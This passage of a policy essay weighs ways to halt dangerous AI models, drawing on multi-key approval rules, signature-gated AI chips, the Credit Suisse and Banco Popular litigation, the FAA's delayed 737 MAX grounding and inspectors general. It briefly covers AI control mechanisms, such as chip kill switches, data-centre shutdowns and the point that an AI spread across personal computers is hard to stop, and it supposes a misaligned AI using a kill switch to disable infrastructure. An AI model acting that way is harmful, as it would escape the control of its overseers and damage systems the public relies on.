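The best number of approvals to require depends on how often the danger is real and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a wrongful halt does 1 unit of harm, a missed halt does 99, and one proposed order in a hundred concerns a dangerous model. The expected harm per proposal is then about 0.28 units if one approval is required, 0.13 if two are, and 0.48 if three are. If more than about 2.5% of proposals concerned dangerous models, requiring just one approval would be best. Title II requires every institution to agree, which makes more sense for an irreversible liquidation than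 for an order that an agency can withdraw the next day.

All these figures assume that the officials decide independently. If one person can dismiss all three and they vote as that person wishes, that person effectively makes the decision alone. With the same error rates as before, a justified halt order then fails with probability 0.2, however many signatures the law requires. An unjustified one passes with probability 0.1, which is a hundred times the probability with three independent officials.

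Even partial control greatly weakens a three-key rule. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the boss dictates all three votes, an unjustified order gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the original 0.001. If the boss actively wants a wrongful order, the remaining protection is mostly the delay and embarrassment of firing people who refuse to sign.

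Title II does fairly well by this test, at least on paper. The president can dismiss the treasury secretary at will, but under the Federal Reserve Act can remove a Federal Reserve governor only for cause. The committee that votes on the Commerce Department's Entity List is weaker because its members come from departments whose secretaries all serve at the president's pleasure. Having several departments vote therefore adds less independence than it seems to.

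Officials with secure jobs can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC each employ their own bank examiners, but three officials deciding on an AI model might all be reading the same laboratory test report. If that report is wrong, they will probably all be wrong.

### Chips that wait for signatures

An agency could also try to build the approvals into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues described AI chips that would start a large job only after several parties had digitally signed it. Each party would use a secret key to produce a code for that particular job. The chip could check the code, but nobody without the key could forge it. The key holders might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

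The closest existing parallel they found was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents the use of a nuclear weapon until more than one authorised person takes part. They called the AI version speculative and thought only extreme scenarios might justify it. A related design would give each chip a digital licence that the regulator renewed periodically. When a licence expired, the chip would stop or slow down, so officials could end a training run by not renewing the licences.

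Title II requires several approvals to stop a company, whereas these chips would require several approvals to let it start a training run. If all three key holders must sign before a run begins, any one of them can halt it by refusing. If each has a 0.1 probability of wrongly refusing a safe run, the probability that at least one does so is 0.271, the highest figure for wrongful halts in the table. A design that protected developers as Title II protects financial firms would let the chips run by default and stop them only when enough key holders signed a halt order. However, a developer could try to stop that order from reaching the chips.

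Sastry and colleagues noted that the scheme might either spread power or give each veto holder a great deal of it. They also pointed out that key holders would need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and that those details could be valuable trade secrets. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For instance, a developer might prove that a run stayed below a size limit without disclosing the model's design.

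The technology was far from ready in 2025. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave hardware mechanisms for monitoring or restricting AI chips its lowest readiness rating, meaning that not even functional prototypes existed. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so they had no obvious reason to play down a tool that would help. No chip maker appears to have brought a chip with multi-party signing to market by late 2026, and new chips would not change the ones already in data centres.

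Barnett and colleagues gave their highest rating to data-centre controls, which let staff or equipment on site shut chips off. They thought an AI system confined to data centres would be fairly simple to stop, but doubted that anyone could stop one that had spread widely across personal computers. An agency that wanted three approvals in 2026 could therefore require three signatures on a legal order and send the order to the companies that run the data centres.

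Chip makers object to built-in kill switches on security grounds. In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Nvidia had a commercial reason for this position, since Chinese regulators had just questioned it about possible backdoors in the chips it sold in China. But Sastry and colleagues shared the concern, and added that a misaligned AI system might also use such a switch to disable computing infrastructure.

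Requiring several keys would help if a thief stole one of them, but not if the part of the chip that checks the signatures had a flaw. The US government had a similar problem in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that let officials listen in if they had a warrant. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key, so neither could eavesdrop alone. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way, without needing either agency's half, to use the chip's encryption while giving the government nothing it could use to recover the key.

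## Review after the fact: Credit Suisse and Banco Popular

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act gives a judge one day to review the Treasury's decision to seize a firm before the seizure takes effect. Switzerland and the European Union let the authorities' order take effect first, and people who lose money because of it can sue afterwards. Credit Suisse bondholders waited two and a half years for a first ruling, and investors in the Spanish bank Banco Popular waited five.

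### The Credit Suisse bonds

On 19 March 2023, the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse, its largest Swiss rival, which was close to collapse. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, later reported that state guarantees granted under emergency law had made the rescue possible (Bundesrat 2024).

The same day, the banking regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds immediately. These bonds count towards the capital that protects a bank's depositors. They usually pay more interest than ordinary bonds because buyers agree to lose their money in a crisis defined in the contract. The Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) puts the face value of the written-off bonds at about 16.5 billion francs. Part of FINMA's authority came from an article allowing such write-offs, which the Federal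 Council had added to an emergency ordinance earlier that day. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received UBS shares.

About 3,000 bondholders challenged the order in some 360 cases. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), FINMA argued that the order was a political act of state security that no court could review. The Federal Administrative Court disagreed and revoked the order in a pilot case on 1 October 2025, 927 days after FINMA issued it.

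The judges began with the bond contract, which let the bank write off the debt after a "viability event". FINMA and UBS said the events of that weekend met the contract's conditions. The court held that they did not, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state had only supplied it with cash.

FINMA therefore needed a law that let it take the bondholders' property, and the court found none. The Banking Act allows protective measures when a bank is close to insolvency, but the judges considered it too vague to justify cancelling the rights of third parties. They also found the new emergency article unconstitutional, partly because it violated the guarantee of ownership and exceeded what the government may do by emergency ordinance.

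The court did not decide whether anyone had to restore the bonds. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the Federal Administrative Court's *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025) put the other cases on hold until that appeal is over.

Swiss lawyers have criticised the ruling heavily. In *Notrecht und Rechtsstaat*, Chervet and Schank (2026) describe a common complaint in the law journals that the judges read the texts far too formalistically. The constitutional lawyer Paul Richli had already defended the government in a plädoyer interview, *Es ist umstritten, ob Notrecht zulässig war* (2023), saying that the Banking Act did not deal with a case of such extreme urgency. His argument helps to justify using emergency law, but it doesn't address the court's point about the contract.

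The bond appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, 43 months after the order, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). By then the Supreme Court had sided with the government in two related disputes. One concerned a shareholder who had spent 149,900 francs on Credit Suisse shares and sued the state for 140,783. The court announced on 7 October 2025, six days after the bond ruling, that it had dismissed his claim (*Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen*, 2025). In the written reasons, which followed eleven months later, the judges accepted that the conditions for emergency law had existed, although they left some questions open, according to the Bilanz commentary *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026).

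In the other dispute, the Supreme Court held that the finance department had lawfully cut or cancelled bonuses for the bank's top three levels of management, as *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reported on 15 October. The Federal Administrative Court had allowed only a temporary suspension. According to Bilanz, the Supreme Court said the lower court had read the law too narrowly and ignored the legislature's intent.

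FINMA can take some encouragement from this, since the same lower court also read the law narrowly in the bond case. But that case concerns bonds rather than bonuses, and the Supreme Court could accept that there was an emergency and still find that the bond contract did not permit the write-off.

Bondholders have also pursued claims outside Switzerland. In July 2026 a US appeals court in New York rejected a suit against Switzerland, according to *CS-Übernahme* (Frank, 2026). DLA Piper counted at least five formal notices of dispute under investment treaties.

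### The overnight sale of Banco Popular

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that decides what happens to large failing banks in the euro area. A 2014 regulation set out its powers long before Banco Popular got into trouble. The European Central Bank normally decides whether a bank is failing. The SRB must then find that no private solution would work in time and that the public interest requires it to act. The European Commission has 24 hours to endorse the SRB's plan or object to the parts that involve discretion.

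Depositors withdrew huge sums from Banco Popular in the first days of June 2017. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024) sets out what followed. On 5 June the bank asked Spain's central bank twice for emergency cash and received only part of what it wanted. On 6 June the European Central Bank declared Banco Popular failing or likely to fail, and the bank's directors agreed.

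The SRB had hired the accounting firm Deloitte two weeks earlier to value Banco Popular. Deloitte's best estimate was minus €2 billion, within a range from plus €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion. Two banks had examined its books, but one dropped out. At 3:12 am on 7 June the other, Santander, offered one euro. The SRB accepted, the Commission endorsed the plan and the Spanish authorities carried it out, all on the same day. Shareholders and the holders of Banco Popular's riskiest bonds lost their entire investment.

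| Date | Step | Time since the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2017 | The SRB publishes its decision with parts blacked out | 5 weeks |
| 14 June 2018 | Deloitte delivers the valuation used to decide on compensation | 1 year |
| 17 March 2020 | The SRB refuses compensation | 2 years 9 months |
| 1 June 2022 | The General Court upholds the sale | 5 years |
| 22 November 2023 | The General Court upholds the refusal of compensation | 6 years 5 months |
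| 18 June 2024 | The Court of Justice rules on which decision investors can challenge | 7 years |
| 4 October 2024 | The Court of Justice dismisses an appeal by the shareholder Aeris Invest | 7 years 4 months |

### Suing without the full valuation

Investors had to start their lawsuits without seeing the evidence. The first published version of the decision left out figures on the bank's cash crisis and much of the reasoning for wiping out its shares and bonds. The SRB made the redactions to protect financial stability, according to GlobalCapital's *A year on from the Banco Popular resolution*. The SRB released fuller versions, along with the valuations, in February and October 2018, after its appeal panel had begun ordering access. By then Aeris Invest had filed its case.

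In May 2021 the General Court, which hears such cases first, ordered the SRB to hand over the complete documents. Four weeks later the court removed the confidential versions from the case file. Aeris complained that the judges had therefore read material it could not answer. The objection has some force, but the arrangement let someone outside the SRB compare the redacted text with the original.

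About 100 lawsuits depended on five test cases, and the General Court dismissed all five. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 90/22* (2022) describes a limited form of review. The judges would check that the SRB's evidence was accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusions, but would not replace its economic judgement with their own. They accepted that hearing investors before the sale would have defeated the sale's purpose, and that a valuation made so quickly was bound to be uncertain.

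They also held that a bank can be failing even if it owns more than it owes, because it may not have the cash to pay its debts on time. Lack of cash was the immediate problem at both banks. The EU regulation expressly counts it as a ground for acting. The Federal Administrative Court read the Swiss bond contract as not including it, and this difference in wording explains much of why the two results differed.

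In 2022 the General Court said that the investors could challenge the SRB's plan on its own. On 18 June 2024 the Court of Justice, the higher court, held that they could not, because the plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. Investors can still argue that the plan was unlawful, but only in a suit against the Commission's decision. A Spanish foundation, which brought one of the five test cases, had sued only the SRB, and it learned seven years after the sale that its case had been inadmissible from the start. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025) applied the same rule to a Russian bank.

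### No creditor worse off

EU law guarantees a failed bank's creditors only that they will lose no more than they would have in ordinary insolvency proceedings, where a liquidator sells the bank's assets and pays its creditors in order of rank. After the sale, an independent valuer estimates what each group would have received in insolvency. The valuer may use only facts that people could reasonably have known on the day of the sale, and must assume that the state would not have stepped in. If a group would have done better in insolvency, the Single Resolution Fund, which banks pay for, makes up the difference.

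Suppose a bank owes €85 million to depositors and ordinary lenders, and €10 million to bondholders who rank below them. The authority sells the bank and cancels the bonds. If the valuer estimates that a liquidator would have raised €89 million after costs, the bondholders would have received the €4 million left after the first group was paid, so the fund owes them that amount. If the estimate is €84 million, less than 6% lower, the fund owes them nothing.

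For Banco Popular, Deloitte considered liquidations lasting 18 months, three years and seven years, each with a best and a worst case. According to the decision of the Single Resolution Board (2020), assets of €126.3 billion would have fetched between €95.1 billion and €104.1 billion. Even at the top of that range, ordinary creditors would have been €3.3 billion short, and the investors ranked below them would have received nothing. Those investors would have been owed money only if Deloitte's best case was more than about 3% too low. Deloitte also left out the damage that liquidating such a large bank would have done to the Spanish economy, an omission that favoured the investors.

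Deloitte had also carried out the valuation before the sale. Richard East, a lawyer for several large bondholders, said this let the firm "mark its own work" when the SRB could have chosen any of five others, according to EU Reporter. The SRB denied a conflict of interest, *SRB denies conflict of interest claim on Banco Popular* reported. Deloitte was formally independent of both the bank and the SRB. But it had just valued the bank at minus €2 billion, so a finding that investors would have done well in a liquidation would have been awkward for it. Hiring a different firm would have taken some extra time but removed the suspicion.

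The process was slow partly because the SRB let investors comment on its preliminary refusal. It received 2,856 submissions containing about 23,800 comments. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in cases 1141/2019/SRS, 1417/2019/SRS and 1015/2019/SRS* (2019) found the delay reasonable. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Resolution of Banco Popular* (2023) announced that the General Court had upheld the refusal.

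Compensation suits bondholders because a bond is a claim to money. An investment fund owed €4 million at the time of the sale would end up roughly where it would have been if it received about €5.3 million seven years later, which includes interest at 4% a year. Late payment is less help to a pensioner who needed the savings in the meantime, and the Ombudsman noted that many of Banco Popular's investors were individual citizens.

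The Swiss bondholders could win much more than the EU rule would give them. They claim that FINMA had no right to cancel the bonds, so they want them restored in full, regardless of what they might have recovered in an insolvency. In the example above, that would mean €10 million instead of €4 million or nothing.

### Can a sale be final if the order was unlawful?

Neither set of lawsuits was likely to bring the old bank back. UBS has absorbed Credit Suisse, and the Federal Administrative Court revoked only the order about the bonds. Santander asked the Court of Justice to keep its purchase of Banco Popular in force even if the investors won, as the EU treaties allow.

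There is a good argument for making such orders final. Santander had about a day and a half to examine Banco Popular's records before it bid. A buyer in that position will offer less, or nothing, if a court might take the bank away years later, and without a buyer, depositors keep withdrawing their money. Investors in other banks also need to know quickly who will bear the losses.

Protecting the transfer and paying compensation separately meets most of this concern, but not all of it. FINMA describes the write-off as part of the overall package for the merger. If UBS had to restore 16.5 billion francs of bonds, it would have paid far more for Credit Suisse than it agreed to. *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025) reports that it is unclear whether UBS would be liable. Eight years after Santander bought Banco Popular, the Court of Justice of the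 European Union ruled in *Banco Popular* (2025) that people who had sued the bank before the sale could enforce their claims against Santander.

The next buyer of a failing bank may therefore ask the state to cover such risks. If the Swiss state had to pay the bonds' full face value, it would cost about 1,800 francs per resident, and few residents had any say in the order.

The prospect of such damages could also make officials hesitate while depositors are leaving. But doing nothing can lead to a lawsuit too. The Credit Suisse shareholder sued the state both for using emergency law in March 2023 and for failing to act in the autumn of 2022. The officials themselves would not have had to pay. Neither case offers clear evidence that officials delayed for fear of damages, though few officials would put that reason in writing.

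A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024, 21 months after the Credit Suisse rescue and well before the courts had finished. According to the Bundesrat, Switzerland's federal government, the inquiry took a favourable view of how the authorities had handled the crisis. It could examine the years of supervision before the collapse but had no power to return anyone's money.

Andreas Stöckli, the other constitutional lawyer in the plädoyer interview, proposed letting people affected by emergency law go straight to the Federal Supreme Court under a fast procedure. That would suit much of the bond dispute. The wording of the contract, the Banking Act and the emergency article were all available in March 2023, so judges could have ruled within weeks, without years of accounting, on whether FINMA had the power it used. They could have decided later who should pay.

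## Aviation: five-day review of emergency orders and the late grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

An American pilot or airline can get a first ruling on an emergency order in about a week, whereas Credit Suisse's bondholders waited two and a half years. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends a certificate immediately, the holder can ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), to decide whether there was really an emergency. This review cannot help when the FAA fails to issue an order. In March 2019, the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying for three days after its second fatal crash, while other countries grounded it.

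### Two emergency powers

The FAA certifies pilots, mechanics, airlines, repair shops and aircraft designs. Before it suspends or revokes a certificate, it normally has to give the holder its reasons and a chance to answer them. An appeal normally puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the FAA can act without giving the holder a chance to answer first. Under the U.S. Code, the order then takes effect immediately and stays in force during the appeal.

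The FAA grounded the 737 MAX under its other, broader emergency power. An administrator who "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" can issue immediate orders to deal with it, with or without notice. The U.S. Code requires the FAA to begin a proceeding about the emergency straight away but sets no deadline for finishing it.

Only emergency orders against certificates get a quick review. The NTSB can review such orders for many kinds of certificate, and the eCFR lists among them the type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. If the FAA had suspended the MAX's type certificate, Boeing could apparently have demanded a ruling within five days. The FAA banned flights instead, so anyone who objected had to petition a federal appeals court, which had no deadline. There is no sign that the FAA chose the ban to avoid the quick review, but an AI agency with two such powers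 could easily choose between them for that reason.

### The 48-hour petition and the five-day ruling

A certificate holder has 48 hours after receiving an emergency order to petition the NTSB to review the FAA's finding of an emergency, and the NTSB cannot extend the deadline. The petition can be a letter with a copy of the order attached. The FAA has two days to reply. An administrative law judge then rules without a hearing, within five days after the NTSB receives the petition. If the judge finds that there was no emergency, the order is suspended until the case is over. Neither side can appeal this ruling to the full board, according to the eCFR.

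The judge must decide whether suspending the order would probably compromise aviation safety, "assuming the truth" of the FAA's factual allegations. Suppose the FAA accuses a mechanic of falsifying inspection records. He could argue that the order is less urgent because he is in hospital and can't work, but evidence that the records are genuine would not help him until later.

A petition can still succeed. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) describes a case in which the FAA revoked a pilot's certificates for allegedly leaving a drug-testing centre before the test was finished. The pilot showed that he had passed a breath test and a drug test he paid for himself at the same centre about three hours later. The judge took this as evidence that he was not an immediate danger and granted his petition.

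The NTSB holds a full hearing on the facts within 30 days of the appeal. It does not have to accept the FAA's findings at that hearing, and it must finish the case within 60 days. A 2012 law, the Pilot's Bill of Rights, also allows the emergency decision to be challenged in federal district court. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* notes that the court must give the decision "substantive independent and expedited review". The order stays in force in the meantime.

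### How often pilots contest the emergency, and how often they win

Few people use the five-day review. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* reports that in the year to September 2025 the agency received 90 appeals against emergency orders and processed 14 petitions contesting the emergency itself. It does not report how many of the 14 succeeded. In 39 cases, certificate holders gave up the accelerated timetable, even though this usually meant a longer wait without a certificate. Some probably needed more than a month to prepare a defence.

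The only success rate found for these petitions dates from 2000, the year Congress created the review. Certificate holders had filed 24 petitions by that October. Six failed on procedural grounds and the other 18 lost, according to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam*. At the time, judges asked only whether the FAA had abused its discretion. The NTSB adopted a somewhat less deferential test in 2003.

Older figures give a rough idea of how often the orders themselves were wrong. The GAO's *FAA's Use of Emergency Orders to Revoke or Suspend Operating Certificates* (1998) examined 3,742 emergency cases that the FAA closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997. More than three-quarters ended in a suspension or revocation. The FAA dropped 170 cases and another 52 ended in a reversal, so in about 6% of cases someone immediately lost a certificate through an action that was later dropped or reversed.

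The GAO also found that in half of these emergency cases the FAA took more than about four months to issue the order after learning of the violation, and in some it took over two years. Meanwhile, the holders could keep flying or repairing aircraft. FAA officials said that complex cases and falsified records took longer to investigate. That explains the delay, but such a long delay makes it harder to argue that the holder could not have had a hearing first.

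### Does the test favour the FAA?

Pilots and operators have complained about the test for years. The pilots' association AOPA says it is "virtually impossible" to overturn an emergency determination because judges assume the FAA's allegations are true. A lawyer for the business aviation group NBAA (2012) called the practice "fundamentally unfair". Groups including NBAA wanted judges to consider how long the FAA had known about a violation before calling it an emergency. A transport union suggested requiring the FAA to show that it would probably win the case.

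Air Trek, a small air carrier, had a particularly strong complaint. The FAA revoked its certificate by emergency order, but the NTSB later found the FAA's case unsupported and awarded the company its legal fees.

The NTSB considered these objections but kept the test. In its *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), the NTSB explained that it could not arrange a hearing and write a sound decision in five days. It had only four judges for the whole country, and by 2025 it had three, with one position vacant. It also argued that courts deciding on temporary injunctions do not hold full trials either. This comparison is weak, because a judge deciding on an injunction can weigh both sides' evidence. The NTSB made one concession by requiring its judges to accept relevant evidence about the urgency.

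Anthropic would probably have lost a five-day review of this kind in June 2026, because its dispute with Commerce was largely about facts and a judge would have had to assume that the government was right about them. Still, the company would have had a written justification and any releasable parts of the investigation report, then a hearing within a month before someone outside the department, none of which it had.

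### Three days in March 2019

The first 737 MAX crash, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia, killed 189 people in October 2018. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The FAA responded with an emergency directive reminding pilots how to counteract this, while Boeing worked on a permanent fix. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed 132 days after the Lion Air crash, killing all 157 people on board.

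| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday 10 March | Flight 302 crashes six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa |
| Monday 11 March | China and Indonesia ground the MAX; the FAA tells other regulators that it still considers the aircraft airworthy |
| Tuesday 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's aviation agency ban it; the FAA says it has no basis for a grounding |
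| Wednesday 13 March | Canada bans it; the United States follows a few hours later |

The FAA was the last authority in the world to ground the 737 MAX, according to AIN (2019). AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reported that President Trump announced the grounding himself. Boeing said it remained confident in the aircraft but recommended suspending flights.

The FAA set out its evidence in the order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). The wreckage showed how the aircraft was configured just after takeoff, and newly refined satellite tracking data showed how it had flown. Together they indicated "some similarities" with the Lion Air crash and a possible shared cause. Canada had also cited satellite data.

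The order had no end date and lasted 616 days. The FAA withdrew it in November 2020, but its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required airlines to make corrections, carry out maintenance and retrain their pilots before flying the plane again.

### The FAA's reasons for waiting

Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, said the agency had been "resolute that we would not take action until we had data", according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). Waiting for data is a sensible principle because crashes have many causes. A regulator that grounds a model after every crash will often be wrong and will struggle to say what the manufacturer must fix. China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, so American officials had some reason not to treat its decision to ground the plane as purely technical.

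The FAA already had a good deal of data. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, a figure the House Transportation Committee published during its investigation. The FAA judged that its warning to pilots would keep the risk acceptable until Boeing changed the software, but a second crash within five months of the first was strong evidence against that judgement.

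The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that some FAA engineers wanted to ground the aircraft immediately after the second crash. One preliminary analysis put the chance of another accident within 60 days at about 25%. Managers waited for better flight data, and nobody completed the analysis. If the risk was spread evenly over the 60 days, three and a half days of normal flying carried about a 1.7% chance of a third crash. The real risk was lower because other countries were grounding their aircraft. But US airlines had only about seventy MAX jets, and idling them for half a week would have cost little compared with that risk.

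### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing pays and promotes these people, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA. Congress encouraged more delegation in a law signed three weeks before the Lion Air crash.

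*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House committee's Democratic majority, called the result "conflicted representation". It found that some authorised Boeing employees had known about safety problems and not told the FAA. One had agreed to a plan to avoid describing MCAS as a new function, because that description might have led to more scrutiny and more pilot training. The report also found that FAA managers had overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour, including over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

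The inspector general reached similar conclusions. His office's 2020 timeline showed that Boeing was handling 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans by November 2016. *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021) found that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS, partly because Boeing had presented it as a minor change to an existing system. It also found that the delegation arrangement did not adequately protect the authorised employees from pressure by their employer.

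Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who does certification work on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and their employees have whistleblower protection. The act still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, and it did not change the emergency power that the FAA had been slow to use.

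The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. It grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, although nobody had died. The new law may have contributed little to this speed. A hole in the fuselage is easier to interpret than flight-path data, and the FAA had good reason to avoid being the last regulator to act again.

### Courts and the order nobody issued

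Nobody could have gone to court on 11 March 2019 and obtained a grounding by 13 March. The U.S. Code lets people with a substantial interest ask an appeals court to review an FAA order, but there was no order to review. A passenger could have asked the FAA to act and later sued over unreasonable delay, but that takes months at best.

Boeing, by contrast, could have challenged a hasty grounding. An official who worries mainly about losing in court therefore has a reason to wait, even if they don't favour the company.

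Foreign regulators provided the most effective pressure. They could ban the plane under their own laws without the FAA's approval, and each new ban made the American position harder to defend. Something similar could happen with AI if several governments can test a model and block it in their own markets. This pressure would work less well if they all relied on the same developer's test results, or if the danger came from a model running inside the developer's own data centres.

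It is harder to tell whether capture caused the delay. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a demanding standard of proof. An investigator has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused much of the shift.

The certification of the MAX comes fairly close to meeting that standard, but the three-day delay does not. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, phoned Trump on Tuesday to defend the aircraft, plainly hoping to influence the decision. But the FAA had already taken its position on Monday, and Trump announced the grounding the day after the call. More likely, years of relying on Boeing's judgement had made FAA managers slow to doubt it. That would still be a kind of capture, though one that leaves no direct evidence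 of pressure.

The FAA may have treated large and small operators unequally when revoking certificates. Between January 1987 and May 1991, it issued 52 emergency revocations against air taxi and commuter operators and none against a major airline, according to the GAO's *Emergency Revocation Orders of Air Carrier Certificates* (1991). Major airlines may have been safer, but they also had more lawyers, and shutting one down would have stranded far more passengers.

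### What is known about AI firms' influence

Research on AI firms has documented influence much better than capture. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen described companies shaping the agenda, meaning which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mostly about weak or missing regulation.

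These numbers show how many experts raised each subject, not how often companies succeeded, and 17 interviews cannot represent the whole field. The study also predates the government's orders against Anthropic, so it offers little evidence about firms that might want an emergency power used on a rival.

Spending has since grown quickly. *OpenAI has upped its lobbying efforts nearly sevenfold* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reported that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Campaign money soon far exceeded this. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. The group opposes what it considers excessive state regulation and announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. In February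 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules.

Companies in the industry want different things, which makes capture harder to identify. A strict law could benefit the public, a company that finds compliance easy, or both. Campaign spending also affects who sits in the legislature that is supposed to oversee the agency.

People move between companies and government. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, before he became the White House's science adviser in 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic the same year. Neither move shows that anyone favoured a company. Governments need people who understand the technology, and most of those people have worked in the industry or could easily do so.

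AI oversight most closely resembles Boeing's in its dependence on company expertise. In Europe, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the main committee drafting technical standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies. In the United States, government testers rely on developers for early access to models. When Anthropic was negotiating the return of Fable, it also offered the testers staff and computing power. Those resources could improve the tests, but testers who expect to need them again may hesitate to recommend a halt.

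The June order shows that such dependence does not guarantee leniency, since Commerce took a company's models offline even though it wanted that company's help. Proving undue leniency would require a case in which government testers recommended a halt and officials refused, plausibly because of company pressure. No such case involving an AI model has become public, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, since the FAA engineers' recommendation took four years to come out.

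## What inspectors general can find, and how they can be removed

The Transportation Department's inspector general could read the FAA's internal records, which is how the public learned that FAA engineers had wanted to ground the 737 MAX. Inspectors general are the main US officials whose job includes finding out why an agency did nothing. But the president can dismiss those at the large departments, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed 18 of them in one day.

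### What the 1978 act gives an inspector

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978 because it wanted auditors who did not work for the managers they audited. The act created 12 inspectors general, and the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 today. The president appoints those at the major departments with the Senate's consent and must choose them for integrity and ability, "without regard to political affiliation".

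Inspectors general hire their own staff and can read the agency's records directly. They can also subpoena documents from companies, so after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the Commerce Department's inspector general could have demanded Amazon's report on the jailbreak.

Twice a year the inspector general reports on the office's work to the agency head, who passes the report to Congress and may add comments but not change the text. If the inspector general finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the agency head must send the inspector general's report on it to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. Most inspectors general must also post audits online within three days of sending the agency the final version.

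Inspectors general can recommend changes but not order them, so they can provide useful evidence to a company whose model is offline but can't put the model back online.

Some agency heads can stop an inspector general's inquiry. The defense secretary may forbid an audit that would expose intelligence matters, sensitive operational plans or other information whose release would seriously threaten national security. The attorney general and the secretaries of the Treasury and homeland security have similar powers. Congress must be told whenever an official uses these powers, which discourages casual use. An inspector with a security clearance can read a secret without publishing it, so officials should seldom need to block the whole inquiry.

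The commerce secretary has no such power. A Commerce agency that issued halt orders would therefore be easier to inspect than the bodies behind the White House's AI review framework, which are in the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments.

### IndyMac's backdated capital

IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, failed in July 2008 and cost the federal deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion. When a bank failure causes a large loss, the law requires the inspector general of the bank's regulator to investigate. The Treasury's inspector general, Eric Thorson, therefore had to examine the Office of Thrift Supervision, the Treasury bureau that had supervised IndyMac.

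In December 2008 Thorson told Senator Charles Grassley that the bureau had let IndyMac backdate $18 million of capital. IndyMac's parent company contributed the money in May, but a senior regulator let the bank count it in its accounts for the quarter that ended on 31 March. Without it, IndyMac would have dropped below the "well capitalized" category and needed special permission to keep taking brokered deposits, which intermediaries place with banks that offer high interest rates.

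Two months before the bank failed, the backdating made it look healthier than it was, though it probably did not cause the collapse. The bureau removed the official from his post. Thorson found that the bureau had allowed backdating at other lenders too, and Congress later abolished it.

IndyMac had no reason to complain about this favour, and its depositors did not know about it. An automatic inquiry helps in such cases because it does not depend on a complaint. An AI law could require one whenever a model that the agency had examined and left running later caused serious harm.

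### The payments to AIG's trading partners

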